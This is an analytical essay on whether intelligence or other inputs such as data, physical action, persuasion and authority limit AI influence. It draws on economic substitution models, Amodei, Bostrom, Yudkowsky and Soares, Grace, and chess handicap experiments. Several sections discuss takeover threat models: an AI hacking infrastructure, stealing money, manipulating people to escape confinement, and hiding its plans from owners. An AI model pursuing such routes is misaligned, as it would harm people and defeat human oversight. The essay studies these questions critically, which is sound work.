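# Is intelligence what limits AI's influence on the world, or is it data, physical action or persuasion?

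## What does it mean to ask which ingredient limits an AI's influence?

How much an AI system can change the world depends on how well it reasons, what it can observe, which machines and people act on its outputs, and what decisions others leave to it. Researchers disagree about which of these limits its influence most. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous assume that intelligence is the main limit, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could obtain everything else it needs. Critics reply that power over the world depends more on data and experiments, physical means, persuasion, or authority that others grant.

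If intelligence is the limit, much more intelligent AI models should have much more influence, and precautions have to begin with the models. If the limit lies elsewhere, controls on laboratories, machinery, payments and public offices matter more, and forecasts of rapid medical or economic progress may need adjusting.

### Intelligence and influence

The question presupposes that intelligence and influence are different things, but a well-known definition of intelligence nearly equates them. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, say that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A recent review, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Read loosely, this definition also defines power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence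 and power*, points out that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. The question would also be empty, because greater intelligence would mean greater influence by definition.

Legg and Hutter have a partial defence. Their definition refers to a wide range of environments, while a dictator's success depends on a particular one that includes his party and secret police. He would presumably do much worse in a different one. But averaging over environments removes whatever an agent owes to its position, so anyone who uses this defence already accepts that position and intelligence contribute separately. Another entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) makes the separation explicit by defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The other parts would include hands, money, measurements and powerful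 friends.

Intelligence here means skill at learning, reasoning, predicting and planning, whether or not whoever has it achieves their goals. This distinction is easy to lose in an argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, identifies three senses of "intelligence" in the book: the capacity to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity of general cognitive effectiveness, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Only the third is close to the definition used here.

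Influence, or power, is the ability to change what happens in the world in a chosen direction. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) models an agent as moving through a tree of choices and chance events, and asks which positions in the tree would be useful to an agent whose goals nobody knows. He counts gaining resources, information and better cognition as ways of gaining power. But he also proves that an agent's options cannot be completely ranked by power, because in many situations we cannot tell which option gives the agent more power without knowing something about its goals. The ranking is more informative when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

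It is safer to consider several kinds of influence separately than to look for one scale. Scientific influence means discovering and inventing things, economic influence means producing and trading them, and political influence means shaping what governments and publics decide. Takeover means that one or more AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse. The limiting ingredient may well differ between these kinds. For example, a new drug needs a regulator's approval, unlike a theorem.

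### The candidates

Besides intelligence itself, four inputs have a serious claim to be the limit:

- **Data.** A data constraint exists where somebody must observe or measure the missing facts, because no amount of reasoning from existing knowledge would yield them.
- **Physical action.** This covers moving, building or operating things, through robots, connected machines, or people whom the AI hires or persuades.
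- **Persuasion.** This means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, and it includes manipulation unless a study separates the two. Studies usually report effects in percentage points: if 44% of people support a policy after talking to a chatbot and 40% do in a control group, the effect is 4 points.
- **Authority.** This is power that others grant through office, law, ownership or trust.

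These ingredients overlap. Persuasion draws on intelligence, hired labour requires money, and people often acquire authority by persuading others to grant it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a different list. It treats effective power as a function of cognitive capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination, together with the surrounding institutions and controls, but does not specify the function's form. Autonomy is a useful addition because it depends on how people deploy a model. The same model, with the same intelligence, has a different influence when it answers single questions than when it runs in a continuing loop of planning, action and feedback with tools attached.

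In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) gives a more everyday list of things that help in gaining power, which includes money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination as well as intelligence. She observes that the usual argument for catastrophic risk assumes a difference in intelligence will eventually outweigh differences in all the others, and she knows of no reason to think so. Whether there is such a reason depends on how the inputs combine.

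### Complements and substitutes

The term "binding constraint" comes from development economics. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik describes a method he devised with Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco for countries with slow growth. Because not all constraints bind equally, a government should find the most serious one before it prescribes a remedy. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, apply the method to workforce skills, perhaps the closest economic analogue of intelligence. The question is whether skills are what a particular country lacks most, not just whether they are useful. Likewise, an AI system's binding constraint is the input that would raise its influence most if it were increased while the others were held fixed.

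What an increase achieves depends on the relation between the inputs. They are complements if each is of little use without the others, and substitutes if more of one makes up for less of another. Economists express both relations, and everything between them, with a single formula:

Y = (Σ aᵢ xᵢ^r)^(1/r)

For AI, Y is influence, each x is the amount of one input, and each a is that input's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The exponent r, which is at most 1, determines how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are complements when r is below zero and substitutes when r is between zero and 1.

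An invented example shows how much the answer depends on r. It has four inputs: intelligence, data, physical action and the cooperation of other people, which combines persuasion and authority. Each starts at 1 with a weight of one quarter, so influence also starts at 1. Intelligence then rises to 100.

| How the inputs combine | Influence if only intelligence rises, to 100 | Influence if the other three also rise, to 10 each |
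|---|---|---|
| The scarcest input decides (r falls without limit) | 1 | 10 |
| Complements (r = −1) | about 1.33 | about 12.9 |
| Intermediate case (r approaches 0) | about 3.2 | about 17.8 |
| Substitutes (r = 0.5) | about 10.6 | about 23.7 |
| Perfect substitutes (r = 1) | 25.75 | 32.5 |

In the r = −1 row, intelligence contributes a quarter of 1/100 and the other three inputs together contribute three quarters, so influence is 1 divided by the total, 0.7525. Even unlimited intelligence could not raise influence past 1 divided by 0.75, or 1.333, so raising it to 100 already achieves nearly all of the possible gain. Doubling any one of the other inputs at that point, such as data, would raise influence to about 1.59. All four inputs limited influence equally at the start, but after the rise intelligence is the only input not worth increasing.

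Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use the same kind of formula for a whole economy, divided into an intelligence sector and a physical one. If the two are complements, returns to intelligence level off however fast AI grows, but if they are substitutes, output can keep rising. Kording and Marinescu suggest that much of the disagreement between AI researchers and economists is about how easily one sector can substitute for the other. Their baseline treats the sectors as complements, but it borrows the degree of substitution from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing. The levelling-off therefore follows from a plausible assumption, and they have not measured it for AI.

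Direct measurement is difficult, as an attempt in a narrower setting shows. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether thinking can replace computing power in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and examined how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Their estimate was 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6.

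Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of the leading models by measuring the input as the number of experiments a firm could run at close to that size. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that the scarcest input sets the limit. The result reversed because the price of a unit of computing fell steeply against wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every firm in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, and the choice between them depends on whether one counts computing power or near-frontier experiments as the input.

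### When intelligence can obtain the other inputs

The middle column of the table keeps data, physical action and cooperation at 1. Those who regard intelligence as the missing ingredient would object that a sufficiently capable system would earn money, order equipment, commission experiments and recruit helpers. The right-hand column shows AI's influence if they are right and each of the other three inputs rises to 10. At r = −1, influence is about 12.9 instead of 1.33. The value of r also matters far less, with the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinking from nearly 26-fold to a little over threefold.

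One input that is hard to acquire can limit an AI system's influence even when the system has plenty of everything else. Suppose data and physical action rise to 10, but people refuse to cooperate, so the last input stays at 1. At r = −1, influence then reaches only about 3.3, roughly a quarter of what it would reach if the last input rose to 10 as well.

The dispute is therefore about whether intelligence can obtain the other ingredients, how fast, and against what resistance. Speed matters because an input that takes ten years to build is fixed for any contest that ends sooner. Kording and Marinescu treat physical inputs as nearly fixed compared with AI. By their figures, the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, whereas the price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025. This is fair evidence of how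 fast an industry moves when people run it, but weaker evidence of how fast it would move if AI systems did the designing and organising, which is the case in dispute.

### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, framed the issue similarly in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. He proposes treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, by asking about its marginal returns: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five factors that would limit even such a system, and expects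 some to become less limiting over time.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's illustration | What intelligence could do about it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and experiments often have to follow one another | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them | Speed up the building of a bigger accelerator |
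| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors compound in chaotic systems and defeat long-range prediction | Very little in the chaotic case, though new instruments can cut through some biological complexity |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trial rules, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trial system, or make human trials cheaper and less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

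Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first. He expects intelligence to increasingly "route around" them over time, although they never quite disappear and physical laws stay absolute. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but with less effect than many people imagine, because the non-intelligence factors would remain. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts this last claim and asks how anyone could be confident that much smarter systems would find no way to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. The objection has some force for data and speed, since Amodei himself describes ways around those limits.

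Two of the five, complexity and physical laws, limit how well any agent could perform, whatever inputs it had. Grace uses "headroom" to mean how much better than the best people it is possible to be at a task. Tic-tac-toe has none, and weather forecasting may have little. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but considers the question open.

When Amodei lists human constraints as a limit, he is describing a good outcome, in which the AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and he sets other cases aside as a matter of risk. Legal requirements can slow a system that respects them, but they would stop a system attempting takeover only to the extent that people could detect what it was doing and enforce the law.

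### Raising one input

By definition, we can test whether an input is a binding constraint by increasing it alone and seeing whether influence increases too. A reader replying to Patel applied this test to politics by asking whether Donald Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten more IQ points. We can also hold intelligence fixed and change something else. If the same model is given tools or permission to act without prior review, any gain in influence must come from something other than intelligence.

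Amodei applies the question to the history of biology. He argues that major discoveries come from a small number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck or lengthy experiments. He adds that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes. Successful projects were also often small and poorly funded. He infers that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The CRISPR case is the most persuasive evidence, because biologists already had an important observation but lacked the idea for using it. The concentration of discoveries among a few people is weaker evidence, since successful scientists also tend to attract better laboratories,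 more money and better colleagues, which makes the effect of skill hard to separate from the effect of these resources.

The same difficulty affects evidence about AI. A new model often arrives with more users, better tools and wider permissions, so a gain in influence after its release does not by itself show that intelligence was the cause. Intelligence is also hard to measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that it is not a single linear quantity, and that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assuming broad ability. Finally, results hold only for the levels tested. In the worked example, adding more intelligence eventually stopped being worthwhile.

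The limiting ingredient may also change over time. If researchers raise an AI's intelligence and hold everything else fixed, they learn whether intelligence limits its influence now, but they prevent the system from using its greater intelligence to acquire whatever else it lacks. To find out whether it would, they have to let it act over time, with opponents present, and check whether the other ingredients increased too.

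## Why do many writers hold that intelligence is the missing ingredient?

Writers who regard intelligence as the missing ingredient usually begin with the human species, whose intelligence seems to have obtained everything else it lacked. In his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how the leading predators of five million years ago had teeth, claws and powerful muscles, while their prey had shells, horns and venom. The ancestors of humans had nothing comparable. They had no steel for cutting stone, their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt metal, and their fingers were too large to manipulate DNA. Anyone judging them by what they lacked would have ruled out almost everything their descendants went on to do.

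Yudkowsky thinks that when people list what an AI would lack, they overlook what intelligence can produce. Some object that professional success takes charisma as well as intelligence, and he replies that charisma also comes from the brain. Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money, and he answers that humans invented both guns and money. For the same reason, he rejects the idea that an AI on the internet could do nothing interesting until somebody built it a robot body. He suspects that many people hear "intelligence" and think of book-learning, as in a chess grandmaster with poor social skills. He uses the word to mean the general ability to work out how to reach a result that looks impossible from the starting point.

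The essay also lists achievements that sound absurd when they are all promised from a single source: a trip to Mars, a grand unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and cures for obesity, cancer and aging. Intelligence may well be the main limit on finding the proof, but the proof is a poor guide to the rest of the list because it needs no patients, laboratory or spacecraft.

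### The comparison with chimpanzees

A shorter version of the argument is that humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of both species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post, summarizes the argument this way before questioning the comparison. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, makes the same point about gorillas. He attributes humanity's position mainly to brains with "a slightly expanded set of faculties", and infers that anything far more intelligent than people could be extremely powerful. He adds that the gap between such a system and people might be closer to the one between an ordinary person and a beetle than to the one between a scientific genius and an ordinary person.

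These writers infer that because a small difference in brains came with a huge difference in power, a larger difference in brains would bring an even larger difference in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes this in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. Davis says that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. He asks what would follow if an AI were to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Grace likewise observes that elephants do not rule gnats. Greater intelligence has led to control of the planet only once, and we cannot tell from a single case whether power keeps rising with intelligence or jumped when one species passed a threshold.

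*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) argues for the threshold. Vinding describes the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans as, in an important sense, a step from zero to one, which nobody can take a second time. On this view, an AI could be much better than people at using language and building on earlier inventions, but its lead over us would not be like our lead over animals that hardly do either.

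Bostrom's own explanation of human success is compatible with this reading. He says greater intelligence lets people transmit culture more efficiently, so that knowledge and technology build up over generations. A commenter in the reading group asks why anyone should then treat general intelligence as the key, when the decisive change may have been a better ability to store and communicate information. Another commenter thinks people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a person with modern technology. A third replies that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. This is a fair point in favour of intelligence, though those humans also had clothing, fire and stone tools, which they had learned to make from one another.

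Some figures in Bostrom's book suggest how much accumulation matters. Around 5000 BC, humanity needed about two centuries to add enough productive capacity to support another million people at subsistence level. The world economy now grows by that amount every ninety minutes, more than a million times faster. Human brains have presumably changed very little in 7,000 years, so almost all of the acceleration must come from the number of people and from what they learned, built and organised in the meantime.

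### Bostrom's six superpowers

An AI would not have to repeat this history, because the world already has machines, markets and billions of potential helpers. Bostrom therefore asks which skills would let an AI use them. He lists six strategically important tasks and says that a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | Skills it consists of | What a system could get with it |
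|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | More intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, decisions by states and organizations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, infrastructure, military robots |
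| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work with economic value | Money for influence, services and hardware |

Persuasion and physical action, which critics propose as alternatives to intelligence, count here as skills or as things that skills can obtain. A system does not need all six skills at the start, because one that is good enough at improving its own intelligence could develop the others. A system with good strategy skills might also get human programmers to concentrate on improving it. How far self-improvement would go depends on what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself.

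Bostrom sets a much higher standard for the superpowers on his list than being very clever. A system has the superpower of technology research, economic productivity or intelligence amplification only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so at most one agent can have each of these at a time. Such an agent would obviously be powerful, but it is harder to establish that an AI could get that far ahead of everybody else.

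*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map of the book, includes a separate premise that an early superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on Earth under its control. The table describes the cognitive means, but the physical means depend on whether the system can turn its skills into equipment and helpers before anybody stops it.

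### The case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the book's online supplement, they answer readers who doubt that one system could be "smarter" in any general sense. They agree that intelligence consists of many skills but say that these overlap substantially, and that it seems silly to insist two people are equals if one is better at one skill and the other is better at two thousand.

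Another part of the supplement, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, describes how intelligence can make up for a shortage of resources, as when a chess champion wins after giving up a piece. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people rarely take this seriously enough, and use the stock market to explain the attitude they recommend. Liking Super Mario is a poor reason to buy Nintendo shares, because other traders know about the game too and their trades have already moved the price. The market makes mistakes, but hardly anybody can predict which ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call a system "efficient" relative to you if you cannot foresee how it will go wrong. A critic who notices that an AI has no money or hands should therefore expect a superintelligent AI to have noticed too, and to have considered every remedy the critic can think of.

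This is a useful check on hasty objections, but it implies only that the AI would choose well among the options it has. A prisoner who plans perfectly may still have no way out of the cell. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review in the magazine Reason, points out that markets satisfy Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence because they both predict and steer. A market's superhuman predictions come from combining what a great many people know.

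MIRI's *The Problem* describes AI's advantage as at least that of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and add two hundred years of scientific progress every week. The arithmetic is right for thinking time, since 10,000 weeks is about 192 years. But MIRI acknowledges that progress also takes testing, so it would not speed up by the same factor, just as a car that is 100 times faster does not make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for test results. Thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the nine years to about eight hours, but the project would still take a year.

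MIRI expects a superintelligence to shorten the last year too. It could plan carefully and run simulations, as designers of space probes do because they can afford few real tests. It could also choose very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which would finish experiments much sooner than human-scale equipment. These are sensible ways to save time, but the amount saved would depend on the technology, and MIRI doesn't estimate it.

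### The procurement argument

All these writers rely on the idea that an intelligent enough system can get whatever else it needs. Bostrom writes that an AI could earn or steal money online and spend it on computing power, data and services. It could also take over robots and automated laboratories by hacking, or persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands". The argument has six steps.

1. Money, computing power, data, helpers and allies are useful for almost any ambitious goal. This is largely true by definition, and nobody disputes it.
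2. Getting them is a matter of prediction and planning: which work will sell, which computer has a flaw, which person will agree to help. This is partly empirical. Planning always helps, but people also acquire things through birth, citizenship or luck.
3. An AI could become much better at this kind of planning than the people and organizations it competes with. This is empirical, and depends on how much headroom there is above the best human performance.
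4. The AI starts with some foothold, such as a network connection, an account or a person who will listen. This is empirical and depends on how people deploy it.
5. It can exchange what it gains first for what it still lacks, for example money for equipment and equipment for data. This is empirical, and the answer may differ from one input to another.
6. It can do all this before others notice and respond effectively. This is empirical too.

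If every step of this argument holds, any shortage of money, physical labor, data or allies is temporary, and only a shortage of intelligence would last. Because several of the steps are empirical, people who agree about how intelligent AI will become can still disagree about how powerful it will be. According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book leaves three questions unsettled, including whether an AI with unintended goals could overthrow humanity.

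How much each step matters depends on the kind of influence. To gain economic influence by doing useful work, an AI does not have to act faster than an opponent, so the sixth step hardly matters and slow procurement may be good enough. A takeover needs all six steps, and it would also fail if there were a single essential input that the AI could not buy, steal or obtain by persuasion in time.

The fact that intelligence can obtain money does not make intelligence fundamental, because money can also buy intelligence. Governments and companies already hire clever people, and they can now rent AI models as well. Bostrom remarks that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Defenders of the argument would have to show that it is easier to turn intelligence into money than to turn money into intelligence. They could reply that bought advice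 is only useful if it is honest, and an AI with goals of its own might keep its best plans to itself. This is a good reply when the concern is AI takeover, but it has little force where AI systems do what their owners want.

### Grace's objection

MIRI expects a superintelligence to win a war against humanity because it would have better technology, just as a 21st-century army would against an 11th-century one. But 11th-century soldiers and engineers were presumably no less intelligent than modern ones. The modern army would win because it has another thousand years of accumulated knowledge and an economy that can build the technology this knowledge makes possible.

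Grace bases her objection on this difference between a mind and what it inherits. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everybody who lived between them, not from his own. Bob also benefits from better coordination. Alice's world might manage, at most, an occasional gathering of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks, instant messaging and the internet. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence by itself achieves almost nothing, only "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

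Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), who study cultural evolution, similarly argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that sharing information within communities and across generations, more than innate brainpower, made humans clever enough to live in nearly every ecosystem and to make vaccines and aircraft.

Her second example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally able scientist. Grace argues that if a hundred thousand people can together produce a new weapon, we should not expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to produce a better one. An AI twice as smart as any human also would not have technology twice as good as everyone else's, but it could earn a larger share of the technology that society already has. In practice, even that share might go to the AI's owners, who would sell its work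 and keep the proceeds.

Alice is a poor model for an AI, because she lacks the knowledge that later generations accumulated, and an AI can be trained on a great deal of it. The Manhattan Project is a better model. Grace uses it to show the limits of a single mind, but it shows the need for physical action just as much. Most of those hundred thousand people built and operated the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. A thousand more people as capable as von Neumann might have shortened the design work considerably, but they would still have needed the plants.

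### Copies and shared knowledge

Defenders of the intelligence view can accept most of what Grace says about humans but deny that AI is in the same position. Developers train AI models on a large part of what people have written, so a model begins with far more of humanity's shared knowledge than any one person could learn. An essay on the online forum Edge adds that each new copy of an AI, unlike a human child, can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that some digital minds could share memories directly, and that copies could have the same goals, which would make cooperation easier. Passing on whole skills without teaching them might be as new a way to accumulate knowledge as language once was, which would count against Vinding's claim that the step humans took cannot be repeated. Nobody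 knows whether the effect would be as large as that of language.

Those who give this reply think a society of AI systems should be compared with a human society. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AI of human ability could come to rival humanity in population and resources. Amodei describes a scenario with millions of copies of an AI, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, or a hundred times the workforce of the Manhattan Project.

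Grace partly agrees. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at coordinating and at extracting information from humanity's stockpile, which may put them in an even stronger position than the simple argument from individual intelligence suggests. She also limits her conclusion about society-level achievements to entities that are not "society-scale". She still doubts that AI systems would have full access to what society knows. Some knowledge exists only in customs, in copied habits, or in the layout of a factory whose owner could not write down everything its builders knew. An AI may also lack the rights and positions through which people use their society's knowledge.

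Extra copies of an AI would help most with work that divides into separate parts. *Superintelligence 5* notes that ten people looking for the same fact online find it only a little faster than one. Identical copies may also share the same blind spots, whereas human groups often gain from members who know different things and approach problems differently.

A commenter on that post goes further and doubts that adding scientists produces more discoveries at all. Using four lists of important advances, he found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If that held for AI, a million copies would discover little more than a thousand. But such lists tend to include roughly as many entries for each period, however much people discovered, so they would show falling productivity in any growing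 field. A physicist in the same discussion thinks discoveries have become harder to make, because in his own work on graphene each experiment worth publishing was much harder than the last. The original commenter blames poor organization, since scientists cannot read or even notice most of what others publish. AI systems that could read everything would have less trouble with that, but they would still face harder experiments.

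Grace's objection therefore works well against a single AI somewhat more capable than the best scientist, but much less well against millions of copies. The single AI would be in von Neumann's position, an exceptional contributor to projects that need many others. Millions of copies with access to most written knowledge would have much of what she says made humans powerful, including numbers, a shared inheritance and good communication. But Grace points out that advanced AI will compete with people who have AI tools of their own, so the gap between the two sides may be smaller than a comparison with unaided humans suggests.

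The reply from copying also changes what the defenders are claiming, because making a model more intelligent does not by itself create more copies of it. Each additional copy needs computing power that its owner agrees to provide or that the system buys or steals. An AI that cannot get this computing power remains a single capable mind, and Grace's objection applies to it in full.

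## How large a disadvantage can greater intelligence overcome?

An AI that starts without money, machines or allies might still prevail by making better use of what little it has. How far that can go depends on how much extra skill makes up for a given shortage of everything else. Chess is one of the few areas where this has been measured. A strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some of the pieces, and the handicap at which the two score equally shows how much material the difference in skill is worth.

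### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher, the weaker player should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Masters have ratings of about 2200, and the top player, Magnus Carlsen, has 2853. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100, compared with 3549 for the chess program Stockfish 14. By the formula, titotal would win about one game in 1.3 million with equal pieces. Titotal then played against Stockfish at full strength but with some of its pieces removed.

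| Stockfish starts without | The amateur's results |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost all of a few games |
| A rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more |
| Two bishops | Won two of four |
| The queen | Won nine of ten |

Players usually count a queen as worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. Without its queen, Stockfish had 30 points of material against the amateur's 39. The amateur exchanged pieces at every opportunity, because fewer pieces meant fewer traps and a larger relative advantage. Trading off all the bishops and knights would leave 27 points against 18, turning a 30% advantage into a 50% one.

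An advantage that takes a long time to use may be lost before it matters, as in the rook games. The amateur did far worse when ahead by a rook than when ahead by two bishops, though a rook is worth only one point less. Rooks start in the corners and do little until late in the game, so the two sides were in effect equal for many moves, and Stockfish used that time to win material back.

The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compares humanity facing a superior AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and sees no point in discussing the details of a game you can't expect to win. titotal answers that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish.

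The value of a handicap depends on the weaker player's skill as well as on the handicap's size. The blogger titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player just below grandmaster level, about 600 to a good club player, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Resources and skill are therefore partly complements, so humanity's lead in resources would be worth more if people used it competently. titotal also suggests that a less intelligent AI that people can control might help them beat a more intelligent one.

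### Engines trained to play at a disadvantage

The post also appeared on LessWrong as *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, where several commenters objected that Stockfish is bad at this kind of game. It chooses moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply, so when it is far behind, it passes up risky moves that would fool a person but fail against a perfect player. One commenter has trouble practising endgames against it because its king flees to delay checkmate, when staying to defend would make the win harder.

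*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how a player can exploit an opponent's habits. A player who chooses at random, with equal chances for each option, cannot be exploited but gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often. To exploit that habit, the player has to play paper more often and accept some risk. Several people outside the regular Leela project have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network chess engine, to take such risks in odds games. According to a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, these versions trained against networks that imitate human players.

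Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in which the engine started without a knight. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara faced a standard network and won six games, drew two and lost two. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, faced a network trained to play at a handicap and won one, drew seven and lost six. In the games played at the same fast speed, Navara won four of six and Liang none of ten. The samples are small, but the handicap and the human's strength hardly changed, so the engine's skill likely explains the large difference in results. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a network trained for handicap play won 14 games, drew two and lost two against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman.

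More time to think helps the human a great deal but doesn't help the engine, which moves within a second or two whatever the time limit. The results below come from Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a 2025 forum exchange between Kaufman and Blass that includes Kaufman's accounts of the games.

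| Engine starts without | Opponent | Human's time per game | Engine's wins–draws–losses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 13–2–1 | Chessdom |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1–5–2 | Blass |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39–11–9 | Leela Chess Zero |
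| A rook | Jerusalem players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18–8–5 | Leela Chess Zero |
| The queen | Players with online ratings above 3000 | 1 minute | 338–50–58 | Blass |

Nakamura is one of the strongest fast players in the world, and Benjamin, a former US champion, was rated 2473. Even so, Benjamin did much better with an hour on the clock than Nakamura did with three minutes. Nakamura also lost 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) says he was surprised that the larger handicap made so little difference.

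At rook odds, the engine played like someone rated about 2900 in the fast games and about 2300 in the slow ones. Human play at those two speeds usually differs by about 500 points, so thinking time seems to matter slightly more with a handicap. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat the engine played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by a version of Stockfish, and some people lost with 90% or more. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings suggest, so the engine may have done better than its score indicates. The Leela Chess Zero team estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even when the engine lacks a rook, and about 2600 when it lacks a knight. The world's best players would still win a slow match at either handicap, though Blass (2025) reports that Kaufman and others on the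 team expect the engine to beat them at rook odds eventually.

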